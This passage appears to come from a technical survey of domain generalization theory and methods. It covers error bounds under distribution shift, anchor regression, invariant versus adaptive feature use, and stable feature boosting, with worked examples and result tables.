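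The assumptions behind these bounds vary. Some bounds compare a training environment with a new one for which the builders have inputs but no target values. Others allow any change that doesn't affect the relation between the target and its causes, and others allow only changes up to a chosen size. Several recent bounds treat environments as random draws from a population and address how many the builders need to see.

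### Comparing two environments

Much of the work on matching representations starts from a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. For any predictor h in the set of candidates,

Error in the new environment ≤ error in training + d + λ.

Here d is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidates, between how often the pair disagrees in one environment and how often it disagrees in the other. λ is the lowest sum of the errors in the two environments that any single candidate can reach. With a finite sample, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.

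To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate that reaches λ. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d higher than in training, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Builders can estimate d without target values from the new environment, because disagreement between two predictors doesn't involve Y. In practice they train a network to tell the environments apart, and if it fails, d is probably small. One strategy is therefore to learn a representation R that has the same distribution in both environments and predicts Y well in training. This ignores λ, which nobody can compute without target values from the new environment. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Domain Adaptation*, point out a tradeoff between d and λ. When a representation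 discards information, d falls or stays the same, while λ rises or stays the same.

In the running example, suppose N agrees with Y 80% of the time in training and 20% in the new environment. N is a fair coin in both, so the representation R = N has the same distribution in both environments. Its training error is 20%, compared with 25% for R = C. R = N is therefore at least as good as R = C on both distribution matching and training error, but its error in the new environment is 80%.

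Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that matching can ruin accuracy even when one rule predicts perfectly in both environments. In their example, the input x is a single number. In training, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and Y is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the new environment, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and Y is 1 when x is below 3/2. The rule "Y is 1 if x lies between −1/2 and 3/2" is always right in both.

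Let R be x + 1 for negative x and x − 1 for positive x. R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both environments, so its distributions match perfectly. But Y is 1 in the upper half of that range in training and in the lower half in the new environment. At every value of R, any predictor is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. A model with no training error is therefore always wrong in the new environment. The Ben-David bound still holds because the transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1.

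Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ with how much the probability of Y given the input or representation differs, on average, between the two environments.

| | R = N | R = C |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 20% | 25% |
| d | 0 | 0 |
| λ | 100% | 50% |
| Ben-David bound | 120% | 75% |
| Change in the probability of Y given R | 60% | 0 |
| Bound from Zhao and colleagues | 80% | 25% |
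| Actual error in the new environment | 80% | 25% |

The Ben-David bound is loose for C because λ includes the unavoidable noise from both environments. The newer bound is exact here, but its last term also depends on target values that the builders don't have.

### When the target's distribution changes

Matching representations also fails when the target values are more common in one environment than in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that

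training error + new error ≥ ½ (√JS(Y) − √JS(R))²,

provided that JS(Y) is at least as large as JS(R). JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two environments. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it runs from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they don't overlap. As Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, restate the result, a perfectly matched representation with no training error has a new error of at least JS(Y)/2.

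Suppose 80% of applicants repay in the training environment and 20% in the new one. The divergence is 0.28 bits, so the error in the new environment is at least 14%. This bound is very loose. Zhao and colleagues derive it from an inequality that gives 28% when the training error is exactly zero. Zhao and Gordon's limit for demographic parity, with the environment in place of the protected group, raises the bound to 60%.

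The lower bound also misses failures unrelated to how common each target value is. In the example with the single number x, half the cases have Y = 1 in both environments, so the bound is zero even though the errors add up to 100%. The paper acknowledges that the bound isn't always tight.

They also trained networks to recognise digits in one dataset while an adversary pushed the representation of that dataset to match that of a second. They used four pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the second dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. We would expect this decline from the theorem, but it could also occur if the network matched some digits with the wrong counterparts. In either case, builders without labels from the second dataset wouldn't know when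 to stop training.

### Matching within each class

A better aim is to match the representation separately for each target value, or class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift:

P(R | Y) is the same in both environments.

Matching each class's distribution across environments is conditional independence given the target, with the environment as the nuisance variable. Unlike matching the overall distribution, it allows a perfect predictor when the classes' shares change. The two kinds of matching are usually incompatible. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that no representation can achieve both if the shares differ and no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. For example, if cows look alike in both environments and so do camels, a different mix of cows and camels must give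 a different overall distribution.

Class-wise matching limits the error in a simple way. The error rate for each class stays the same, and the overall error is their average weighted by the classes' shares. It therefore can't exceed the highest class error rate. A model that misclassifies 5% of cows and 15% of camels has an error of 10% when they are equally common and 14% when camels make up nine tenths of the photographs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfect matching:

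change in error ≤ Σ |change in class share| × highest class error rate + a penalty for mismatch within classes.

In this example it allows a change of 12 points, three times the actual one.

The builders still need to match classes in an environment where they don't know the classes. The usual solution is to estimate how common each class has become and reweight the training cases accordingly. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of cows and camels is right about 90% of each, and it labels 74% of the new photographs as camels. If p is the true share of camels, then

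0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74,

so p is 80%. The camels in the training data get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the cows a weight of 0.4. The builders then match the new representations to the reweighted training ones. They use the same weights in the prediction loss, because the best guess for an ambiguous photograph depends on which animal is more common. With many classes, the equations can be numerically unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues look for the non-negative weights that fit them best.

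This calculation assumes that the error rates within each class haven't changed, which is part of what the builders hoped matching would achieve. That assumption can fail badly, as in the example with the single number x. After the transformation, a model with no training error predicts Y = 1 for half of the new cases. The estimated weights are therefore 1 for both classes, and the reweighted representations match perfectly, but every prediction is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted matching implies class-wise matching if the representation splits into separate regions, one for each class, and each class stays in its own region in both environments. Checking this condition requires target values from the new environment.

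Reweighting still corrects for changed class shares when the classes themselves are aligned. Tachet des Combes and colleagues added weights to three existing methods and found that accuracy improved, most of all when the shares differed greatly. Bouvier and colleagues found that when they greatly changed the class shares in the training data, methods based on plain matching deteriorated considerably, while their own weighted method did not. Their method uses the model's predictions in place of the missing target values, so its bound includes a term that can only be approximated.

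### Changes of any strength

For cases with no data from the new environment, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that Y has the same relation to some subset S of the features in every environment, including the new one. The other features may change in any way. They prove that the conditional mean E[Y | S], the best predictor from S alone, then has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor, including those that use every feature.

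To see why, take any environment that satisfies the assumption and replace the features outside S with random noise unrelated to S and Y. The new environment also satisfies the assumption, because the relation between Y and S hasn't changed. The S-based predictor has the same error as before, and no other predictor can do better, because the other features are now useless. Any other predictor therefore has at least this much error in some allowed environment, so its worst-case error can't be lower than that of the S-based predictor.

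As in invariant causal prediction, the direct causes of Y are a natural choice for S if the mechanism that produces Y stays the same and no unobserved variable affects both them and Y. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes such a causal model as the best predictor under arbitrarily strong interventions on the features. Ordinary regression can have unbounded error under the same interventions.

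A bounded error can still be large. Suppose the causes of Y explain 10% of its variance in training, and adding the effects of Y raises this to 70%. If the noise in Y keeps the same variance, the causal predictor's squared error is 90% of the training variance in every environment. The full model's error is 30% as long as nothing changes. No predictor can guarantee an error below 90% against every possible change, but the causal predictor's guarantee may be of little use to a hospital whose equipment changes slightly every few years. Similarly, nuisance-randomised distillation guarantees only that its log-likelihood won't fall below that of guessing from label frequencies.

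*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out that the theorem also doesn't determine which stable subset to use, because each one is optimal for its own family of environments. For the empty subset, the family is all environments in which the distribution of Y stays the same. A model that always predicts the average of Y has the lowest worst-case error over this family, because some of its environments have no useful features. Adding C to the subset narrows the family to environments in which C keeps its relation to Y, which lowers the worst-case error.

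The stable subset with the lowest training error doesn't always have the lowest worst-case error. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives an example in which its worst-case squared error is 3/4, while another stable predictor achieves 2/3. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that using every stable feature isn't always the most robust choice either, and proposes estimating each subset's worst-case error separately. Both results concern the environments that could actually arise, a smaller set than the theorem allows.

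Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in a linear Gaussian model. Y depends on the features in S, and one further feature is an effect of Y whose strength varies randomly between environments. If that strength is zero on average, regression on all the merged data has a higher expected error in a new environment than regression on S. If the average is not zero, the merged regression can have a lower expected error when the strength varies little, but has a higher one when it varies enough. Using only the invariant features S can therefore reduce the average error as well as the worst-case error.

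### Changes of limited size

Real changes are rarely arbitrarily strong. Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed anchor regression for builders who want protection against changes somewhat larger than those in their data. It uses a variable A, called the anchor, that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the hospital or the year. For a linear predictor with weights b, let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error and let P(r) be the part of r that a linear regression on A can predict. Anchor regression minimises

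E[(r − P(r))²] + γ · E[P(r)²].

If A records which hospital a case came from, P(r) is the model's average error in that hospital, and a large γ penalises a model whose predictions are too high in some hospitals and too low in others. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and γ = 0 gives the regression that adjusts for A. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables, a standard method in economics that recovers causal effects if A influences Y only through the features. To compute the solution, the builders only need to multiply the part of the data that A predicts by √γ and run least squares.

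Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts that point in the same directions as those A causes in training and are up to √γ times as large.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose each hospital's equipment adds its own offset A to the nuisance:

Y = C + noise and N = Y + A + noise.

C, A and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best weights have the form (1 − b)C + bN. If v is the average squared offset, the error of this predictor is

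(1 − b)² + b² + b²v.

In training, v is 1. The anchor objective is the same expression with γ in place of v, so minimising it gives the smallest worst-case error over offsets with an average square of up to γ. The solution is b = 1/(2 + γ). The table shows the squared error as the typical offset grows.

| Model | Weight on N | Offsets as in training | Twice as large | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
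| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 9 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| C alone | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 4, the model gives N half the weight that least squares does. It has a lower error than least squares once the offsets are about 1.4 times as large as in training, and a lower error than C alone until they are more than three times as large. Discarding N is the best of these choices only beyond that point.

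N contains information about Y that C doesn't. When the weight b on N is small, the gain from this information is proportional to b, while the harm from the offsets is proportional to b². Some positive weight on N is therefore better than none, unless the offsets are unbounded.

The builders can't learn from the data how large future shifts will be, so they have to choose γ. One approach is to pick a quantile of the error across hospitals and use the γ that minimises it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that for Gaussian data the method minimises a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. In this example, γ = 3.84 minimises the error level that only 5% of hospitals exceed, provided that new hospitals resemble the old ones.

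The guarantee covers only the kind of shift that the anchor has already caused. In the example, the offsets move N up or down but don't alter its relation to Y. If that relation reversed, so that N = −Y + A + noise, the error would be 2.44 for least squares and 1.53 for anchor regression with γ = 4, compared with 1 for C alone. Anchor regression is therefore a poor defence against the reversals in Colored MNIST. One advantage over instrumental variables is that the anchor may affect Y directly or through an unobserved variable. The builders can then no longer recover the causal effects, but the bound on prediction error still holds.

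### Counting lost information as error

Another group of bounds uses log loss to separate two sources of error. Define a model's excess error as its log loss above the best achievable from the full input. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021), show that in a new environment this is at most

information about Y lost by the representation + mismatch between the model's probabilities and the new ones given R.

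The two sides are equal if R is a fixed function of the input. When the agreement between N and Y drops from 80% to 20% in the running example, a model trained on both bits loses no information but has a mismatch of 0.93 bits. The model that uses C alone loses 0.21 bits of information and has no mismatch.

Federici and colleagues also prove that no model can do well in both environments if the relation between the input and Y changes. In this example, their lower bound on the sum of the two excess errors is 0.42 bits if the environments are equally common. The model that uses C has an excess error of 0.21 bits in each environment, so its total is the lowest possible. The model trained on both bits has a total of 0.93 bits.

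Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, draw a less favourable conclusion about invariance. They compare an invariant representation R with an earlier layer Q of the same network, from which R is computed. Their theorem says that the lowest log loss achievable from R in the new environment exceeds the lowest achievable from Q by at least

I(Q; Y | R),

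the information about Y in the new environment that Q contains and R has lost. They argue that models should therefore keep some information specific to each environment. The result needs a set of predictors flexible enough to use that information.

The theorem also compares the best predictors for the new environment, which the builders can't find without target values from there. In the running example, let Q be both bits and R be C. The theorem correctly gives a loss of 0.21 bits from discarding N, but only a model that has learned N's reversed correlation with the target can use those bits. For the model the builders trained, keeping N makes predictions worse by 0.93 bits. The theorem therefore measures the information missing from R, but doesn't show whether a model trained elsewhere could have benefited from it.

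A second theorem from Long and colleagues has terms that builders can estimate. It applies to representations R whose joint distribution with Y is the same in every training environment. Such a representation can't contain more information about Y than the least informative environment provides. Suppose the X-rays from three hospitals contain 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 bits about the diagnosis. The representation can keep at most 0.2 bits at each hospital, so the three training losses rise by at least 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits in total. Under strict invariance, one hospital with poor images can thus raise the training loss at all the others. Builders can use the theorem to estimate this increase, but not to predict how well the model will perform at a fourth hospital.

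Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, hold out one environment at a time and bound its risk by that of the others plus two terms:

Σ |change in class share| × class risk + L · Σ class share × distance between the class's representations.

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. L limits how quickly the loss can change as a point moves. In the running example, the bound is exact for both models, at 80% for the model that follows N and 25% for the model that uses C. The builders have target values for the environment they hold out, so they can estimate every term except perhaps L.

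To get a quantity that a network can be trained to minimise, Yeom and colleagues replace the distance term with a training loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the representation space. This makes the bound much less informative, because two distributions can't be further apart than the diameter of the space that contains them, so the inequality would hold whatever the training loss was. Their method may still work well, and they report better results than earlier methods, but this version of the bound doesn't explain why. For a new environment, the bound also includes that environment's distance from a mixture of the training environments, which nobody can measure in advance.

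### How many environments to see

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume much less about how environments differ. They assume that the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same population, and that at least one candidate predictor has an acceptable error in all of them. They choose the candidate whose highest error across the training environments is lowest.

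Merging the data from all environments doesn't limit the error in the worst one. Suppose one candidate model has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has no errors in half the environments and an error of 50% in the rest. The second has the lower average, 25%, so ordinary training selects it even if an error of 50% is unacceptable.

Dwork and colleagues prove that with n training environments, the share of new environments in which the chosen predictor's error exceeds a threshold τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

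(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

D, which they call the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest set of environments that the candidates can divide in every possible way, so that for each division some candidate has an error below τ − α in one part and above τ in the other. The margin α is how far below τ the best candidate's error must be. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can in general succeed with many fewer environments.

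The running example shows how chance affects the choice. Suppose the only candidates are following C and following N. If the population includes environments where N fails, D is 1 for a threshold of 30% and a margin of 4 points. The builders will choose C if N agrees with Y less than 75% of the time in at least one training environment. If N agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, they will choose N, because its error is lower than C's in both.

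If 10% of environments in the population have agreement below 75%, the builders need to sample 29 environments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these. If the share is 1%, they need 299. The guarantee still holds when they choose N by mistake, because N then probably fails in only a small share of environments. It does not protect the people in those environments, or in environments outside the population.

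D depends on all the environments that might arise, so the builders usually can't compute it, but they can replace it with an upper bound that depends only on the candidates. Dwork and colleagues prove that D is at most of order V · log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 100 features, V is 101. The formula has an unspecified constant, but it suggests hundreds of environments, far more than the two or four in most experiments on invariant learning. D can be much smaller when the environments are all similar.

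This analysis assumes enough cases in each environment to estimate every candidate's error accurately. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) proposes a formula for how many cases are needed. The number falls to a minimum as environments are added. However, the theorem behind the formula is wrong as stated. It implies that with enough data, one shared predictor can perform as well on average as the best predictor for each environment. If Y always equals C in one hospital and −C in another of the same size, any shared predictor that uses C is wrong half the time, however many cases there are. One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a shared predictor fits the environments at least as well as separate predictors would.

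Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, also treat environments as random draws, but they account for the distances between them. Their bound depends on how close the distribution of R in each environment is to the average over all environments, and on the curvature of the representation space. The builders can estimate this closeness for the training environments but have to assume a limit for the others.

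The bound also assumes that the probability of Y given R is the same everywhere. In the running example, this holds when R is C but not when R is N, so the builders would have to remove the nuisance before they could use the bound.

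## Keeping the variable and using it only where it is reliable

Discarding N removes it in every future environment, including those where it would have helped. The main alternative is to keep N and decide in each new environment how much to rely on it. This requires some data from that environment. A batch of unlabelled inputs can be enough, and a few labelled cases give more options.

### When some causes are missing

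The argument for discarding N is strongest when the model's inputs include all the causes of Y. Often they don't, and N may carry information about the missing causes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, offer this as one reason why predictors restricted to causal features often do worse than ordinarily trained ones. For instance, a laboratory measurement can be a proxy for an unobserved physiological state, but the proxy may become unreliable if the laboratory changes how it measures.

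Their example has two causes:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and N = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The builders observe C₂ and N but not C₁. N has no effect on Y, so C₂ is the only observed cause of Y. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂ itself, with a mean squared error of 2, half from C₁ and half from the noise in Y. But N + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so N and C₂ together provide information about C₁. The best prediction from both is C₂ + ½(N + C₂), which lowers the mean squared error to 1.5.

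If a new environment adds noise with variance d to N, the error of this model rises to 1.5 + 0.25d, while the error from C₂ alone stays at 2, so using N helps until d = 2. Using N also gives a larger error than C₂ alone if the average of N itself shifts by more than about 1.4. The other changes in the table make N more useful or don't affect how useful it is.

| New environment | Squared error, C₂ alone | Squared error, C₂ and N |
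|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to N | 2 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ raised by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |

These figures use coefficients fitted to unshifted data. In their own simulation, Zuo and Wang fitted the coefficients to merged data from 60 environments, most of them shifted, which moves the break-even point to about d = 3.9.

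Beyond the break-even point, N harms predictions only because the model still gives it the old weight of ½. If the builders knew d, they would replace the ½ with 1/(2 + d). The error would then be 2 − 1/(2 + d), which is below 2 however noisy N becomes.

A search for stable features can also fail when a cause is missing. If the average of the missing cause C₁ varies between training environments, so does the average of Y for any given value of C₂, or of C₂ and N together, so no subset of the features is stable. A method that then always predicts the overall average of Y has a higher error in every environment than one that uses C₂ alone.

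### Choosing variables from unlabelled data

Extra noise in N can be detected without any target values. In the example, the variance of N minus the variance of C₂ is 2 + d. Noise in C₂ raises both variances equally, so the difference doesn't change. If the average of C₁ hasn't changed, the builders should drop N when the difference exceeds 4.

Zuo and Wang's method learns a rule of this kind from the training environments:

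1. Fit a separate predictor for each candidate subset of the variables, using the merged training data.
2. In each training environment, record every predictor's error and a summary of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that picks a predictor from the summary and keeps the average error of its picks as low as possible.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the rule.

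The rule can also average several predictors. The builders don't need to know which variables are causes, though they can force known causes into every subset. Forcing them in helped in simulations with little training data and very noisy targets, but it can hurt if a supposed cause isn't one.

When Zuo and Wang tested the method on shifts in the average of C₁ and on noise in C₂ or N, its mean squared error was 2.11. Always using both variables gave 2.29, and using C₂ alone gave 3.38. Choosing the better of those two options in every environment would have given about 2.09, so the learned rule was close to the best it could do.

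The method comes with a guarantee if the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same population and no squared error exceeds a limit B. With m training environments, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule available to it by no more than

4r + 2B√(log(1/δ) / 2m) + 2a + ε.

Here r reflects how flexible the rules and predictors are and normally shrinks as environments are added. The term a reflects the sampling error in each environment's measured errors, and ε is how far training fell short of the best fit. With 60 environments and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.32B, almost a third of the largest possible error. The theorem therefore supports using many environments but guarantees little with a few dozen. Even the best available rule may be poor if the summary leaves out relevant information.

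Sometimes no summary of the inputs can show whether to use N. In two rows of the table, the variance of N rises from 3 to 7, once because of noise in N itself and once because of noise in C₁. Nothing else about the inputs changes, and all the variables are Gaussian, so the two input distributions are identical. Yet the builders should drop N in the first case and keep it in the second, where the extra variation also affects Y. Similarly, a hospital whose test results have become more variable may be unable to tell from those results alone whether its patients are more varied or its equipment is less precise.

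Zuo and Wang study linear models where environments differ by shifted averages or added noise. They prove that the means and covariances of the inputs identify the best subset if changes that look the same in the inputs also affect the target in the same way. Only domain knowledge can establish that this condition holds.

The rule also has to be trained on environments in which N failed. When Zuo and Wang trained it only on unshifted environments, its error was 2.42, the same as always using both variables. With five cases per training environment and very noisy training targets, its error was 3.96, compared with 3.34 for always using both variables.

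### Selecting variables or adjusting every coefficient

A more flexible model takes the summary as an extra input and lets every coefficient vary with it, so it can gradually reduce the weight on N as N becomes noisier. In the main simulation, its error was 1.81, compared with 2.11 for variable selection.

The ranking reversed when Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant variables. The flexible model's error rose to 3.02, because it had to estimate how all their coefficients varied, while selection's error was 2.15. Selection also had the lower error, 2.11 compared with 2.36, when the training shifts reached only half the size of the largest test shifts. In unfamiliar environments, the flexible model has to extrapolate its coefficients, whereas selection falls back on predictors fitted to all the data.

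They then compared the methods on two real datasets. The first records hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., along with four weather variables, and they treated each of its 730 days as an environment. The second is census data on about 1.66 million people. The target is the logarithm of income, and there are 51 environments, one for each state and Puerto Rico.

| Method | Squared error, rentals | Squared error, log income |
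|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Too slow to run |
| Selecting variables by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Adjusting every coefficient | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the rentals, selection lowered the error of least squares by about 4%, and the flexible model lowered it by 13%. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset and always predicted the average. Tuning favoured averaging the predictors over picking one, so the rule adjusted how much it relied on each weather variable instead of simply keeping or dropping it.

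The gain on income was only 0.4%, and errors varied much more than that between blocks of states. With 590 columns there were too many subsets to list, so Zuo and Wang gave each column a weight between 0 and 1 that depended on the environment. The guarantee doesn't cover this version. The experiment did show that extrapolation is dangerous. When they replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the flexible model's average error nearly doubled to 1.18, mainly because its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares.

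The two applications show that adapting to the environment can help, and how much it helped in each case, but they do not establish that the useful variables were proxies for unobserved causes.

Unlabelled inputs can also help choose between whole prediction rules. This helps when even the core features relate to the target differently across environments, as when book buyers reward detail and clothing buyers dislike it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train one classifier per training environment on content features and separately record the distribution of style features. In a new environment, they average the classifiers, giving the most weight to those from environments with the most similar style. The classifiers don't use style directly, so it can't act as a shortcut for an individual case.

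The method assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Its error bound also depends on finding training environments with closely matching styles. If the possible styles vary in five dimensions and the number of environments averaged stays fixed, halving that part of the bound requires 32 times as many training environments. Jiang and colleagues report higher accuracy on satellite images and wildlife photographs.

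### Relearning the nuisance from stable predictions

In the running example, builders who trust C to stay 75% accurate can use unlabelled cases to work out how often N agrees with Y, by measuring how often N agrees with C. If N agrees with Y at a rate q, it agrees with C at a rate of 0.25 + 0.5q, which is 65% when q is 0.8 and 35% when q is 0.2. They can't work out q from N's distribution alone, because N is a fair coin in every environment.

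Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a general method, stable feature boosting, in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. They first train a stable model to predict Y from C, using a method such as IRM, and collect unlabelled cases from the new environment. They give each case a provisional label Ŷ, drawn at random so that it is 1 with the probability the stable model assigns to Y = 1. They then train a second model to predict Ŷ from N.

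The builders have to train the two models separately. If they trained a combined model on the provisional labels, using N would not improve its fit, because the stable model already predicts its own labels as well as possible.

The provisional labels contain mistakes, so the second model's probabilities need a correction. Let a₁ and a₀ be the accuracy of the provisional labels among cases with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Then

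P(Y = 1 | N) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | N) + a₀ − 1] / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

The builders can estimate a₀ and a₁ without true labels if the stable model is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time. Finally, they combine the two models by adding log-odds, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1 | C, N) = logit P(Y = 1 | C) + logit P(Y = 1 | N) − logit P(Y = 1).

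The last term avoids counting the overall frequency of Y = 1 twice.

Suppose q has fallen to 0.2 in the running example, with −1 now written as 0. The provisional labels are right 62.5% of the time, and 42.5% of the cases with N = 1 receive the label 1. The correction gives (0.425 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.20, which is the true probability that Y = 1 when N = 1. Observing C = 1 multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by 3, but observing N = 1 now divides them by 4, so the combined model predicts 0 when both are 1. It always predicts the opposite of N and is 80% accurate, compared with 75% for the stable model that supplied its labels.

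The relearned model can outperform its teacher because the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to N among cases with the same Y. The mistakes weaken the apparent relation between N and Y by a known amount, and the formula corrects for this. Even a weak stable model works with enough unlabelled cases, but it needs more of them than a stronger one would because the division magnifies sampling error, by a factor of four in this example.

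Eastwood and colleagues prove that the combined model approaches the best possible predictor for the new environment as the amount of unlabelled data grows, under three assumptions. The relation between C and Y must be the same as in training. In the new environment, C must carry some information about Y, and C and N must be conditionally independent given Y.

A small example shows why the last assumption matters. Let C and N be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. In one environment Y = C × N, and in another Y = C × (1 − N). Both environments have the same distribution of unlabelled data and the same relation between C and Y, but when C = 1, Y equals N in the first and 1 − N in the second. No method could tell the two environments apart without target values.

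### Results with relearned features

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on versions of Colored MNIST in which the colour matched the label at different rates.

| Colour matches the label | Ordinary training | IRM | Stable feature boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 70.4% | 79.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| 20% | 25.1% | 69.8% | 79.3% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 88.7% |

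The method recovered almost all the accuracy lost by discarding colour, whether colour was positively or negatively correlated with the label, and lost almost nothing when colour was uninformative. The correction and the calibration both contributed. In the standard test, where colour matches the label 10% of the time, one round of relearning reached 78.0% accuracy without either and 84.9% with both. Repeating the process with the improved predictions as new provisional labels raised accuracy to 88.1% after three rounds. A model trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%. The researchers did use labelled data from the test environment to choose the initial models' settings, which is common practice on this dataset.

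The gains were smaller on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Models trained on three of the styles and were tested on the fourth, and relearning raised accuracy by two to three percentage points for each style tested. The researchers had no reason to think that conditional independence held for PACS. It definitely failed in one of their artificial datasets, yet accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%. They don't know what weaker condition might explain the gains.

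On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals, relearning made almost no difference. Accuracy in the test hospital was 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both ordinary training and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues expect the method to help only where a stable model already beats an ordinary one, and the stable model did not do so on this dataset. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) extends the approach to environments that affect the label as well as the image.

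### A few labelled cases

Target values can provide information that unlabelled inputs lack. In Zuo and Wang's example, the inputs look the same whether the extra noise is in N or in C₁, but the squared error from C₂ alone is 2 in one situation and 6 in the other, so a few labelled cases could show where the extra noise is.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out how many labelled cases such a choice takes. The builders have plenty of training data and a list of candidate predictors, each a linear regression on a different subset of the variables. Causal knowledge shortens the list. If the builders know the causal graph and which variables have shifted, they may have only one stable candidate to compare with the model that uses every variable. If they know less, they keep every subset that might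 be stable.

In one example, a disease Y has two recorded causes and two symptoms. Y is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus its own noise, with all the noise variances equal to 1. In the new environment, the average of one symptom, N, shifts by t. Predicting Y from the causes alone gives a squared error of 1, and adding the unshifted symptom lowers it to 1/2. The model that also uses N has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so discarding N lowers the error only when t exceeds about 1.2.

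Kostin and colleagues prove that builders can benefit from such a list if the gap in target risk between the best candidate and the others exceeds roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled target cases).

In the disease example, with two candidates that differ only in N, the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the gap. Up to an unknown constant, this number is 6 when t = 0, 150 when t = 1.2 and about 1 when t = 3. Large shifts are easy to detect. A shift near the break-even point is hard to detect, but the wrong choice then does little harm.

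The upper bound also requires plentiful training data, enough overlap between the training inputs and the new ones, and a best candidate that is itself close to the best linear predictor for the new environment. The number of labelled cases must be at least of order d log d, where d is the number of variables. This number doesn't depend on the desired excess risk, whereas a regression fitted only to the new cases needs a number proportional to d divided by that risk.

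Their procedure splits the labelled target cases in half. On the first half, it fits a regression and rejects every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidate survives, it returns the regression, which protects against the case where all the candidates are bad. On the second half, it combines the surviving candidates into a weighted average, rejects those too far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases has a weaker guarantee, because the logarithm divided by the sample size is replaced by the square root of that ratio.

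No algorithm can reliably succeed with much less data. Kostin and colleagues consider two candidates and unlimited training data. They prove that if there are fewer labelled cases than a constant divided by the gap, then for every algorithm there is a problem in which its excess risk is at least one eighth of the gap, with at least some fixed probability. In that case, an algorithm that must pick one of the two candidates picks the worse one. It remains open whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists of candidates.

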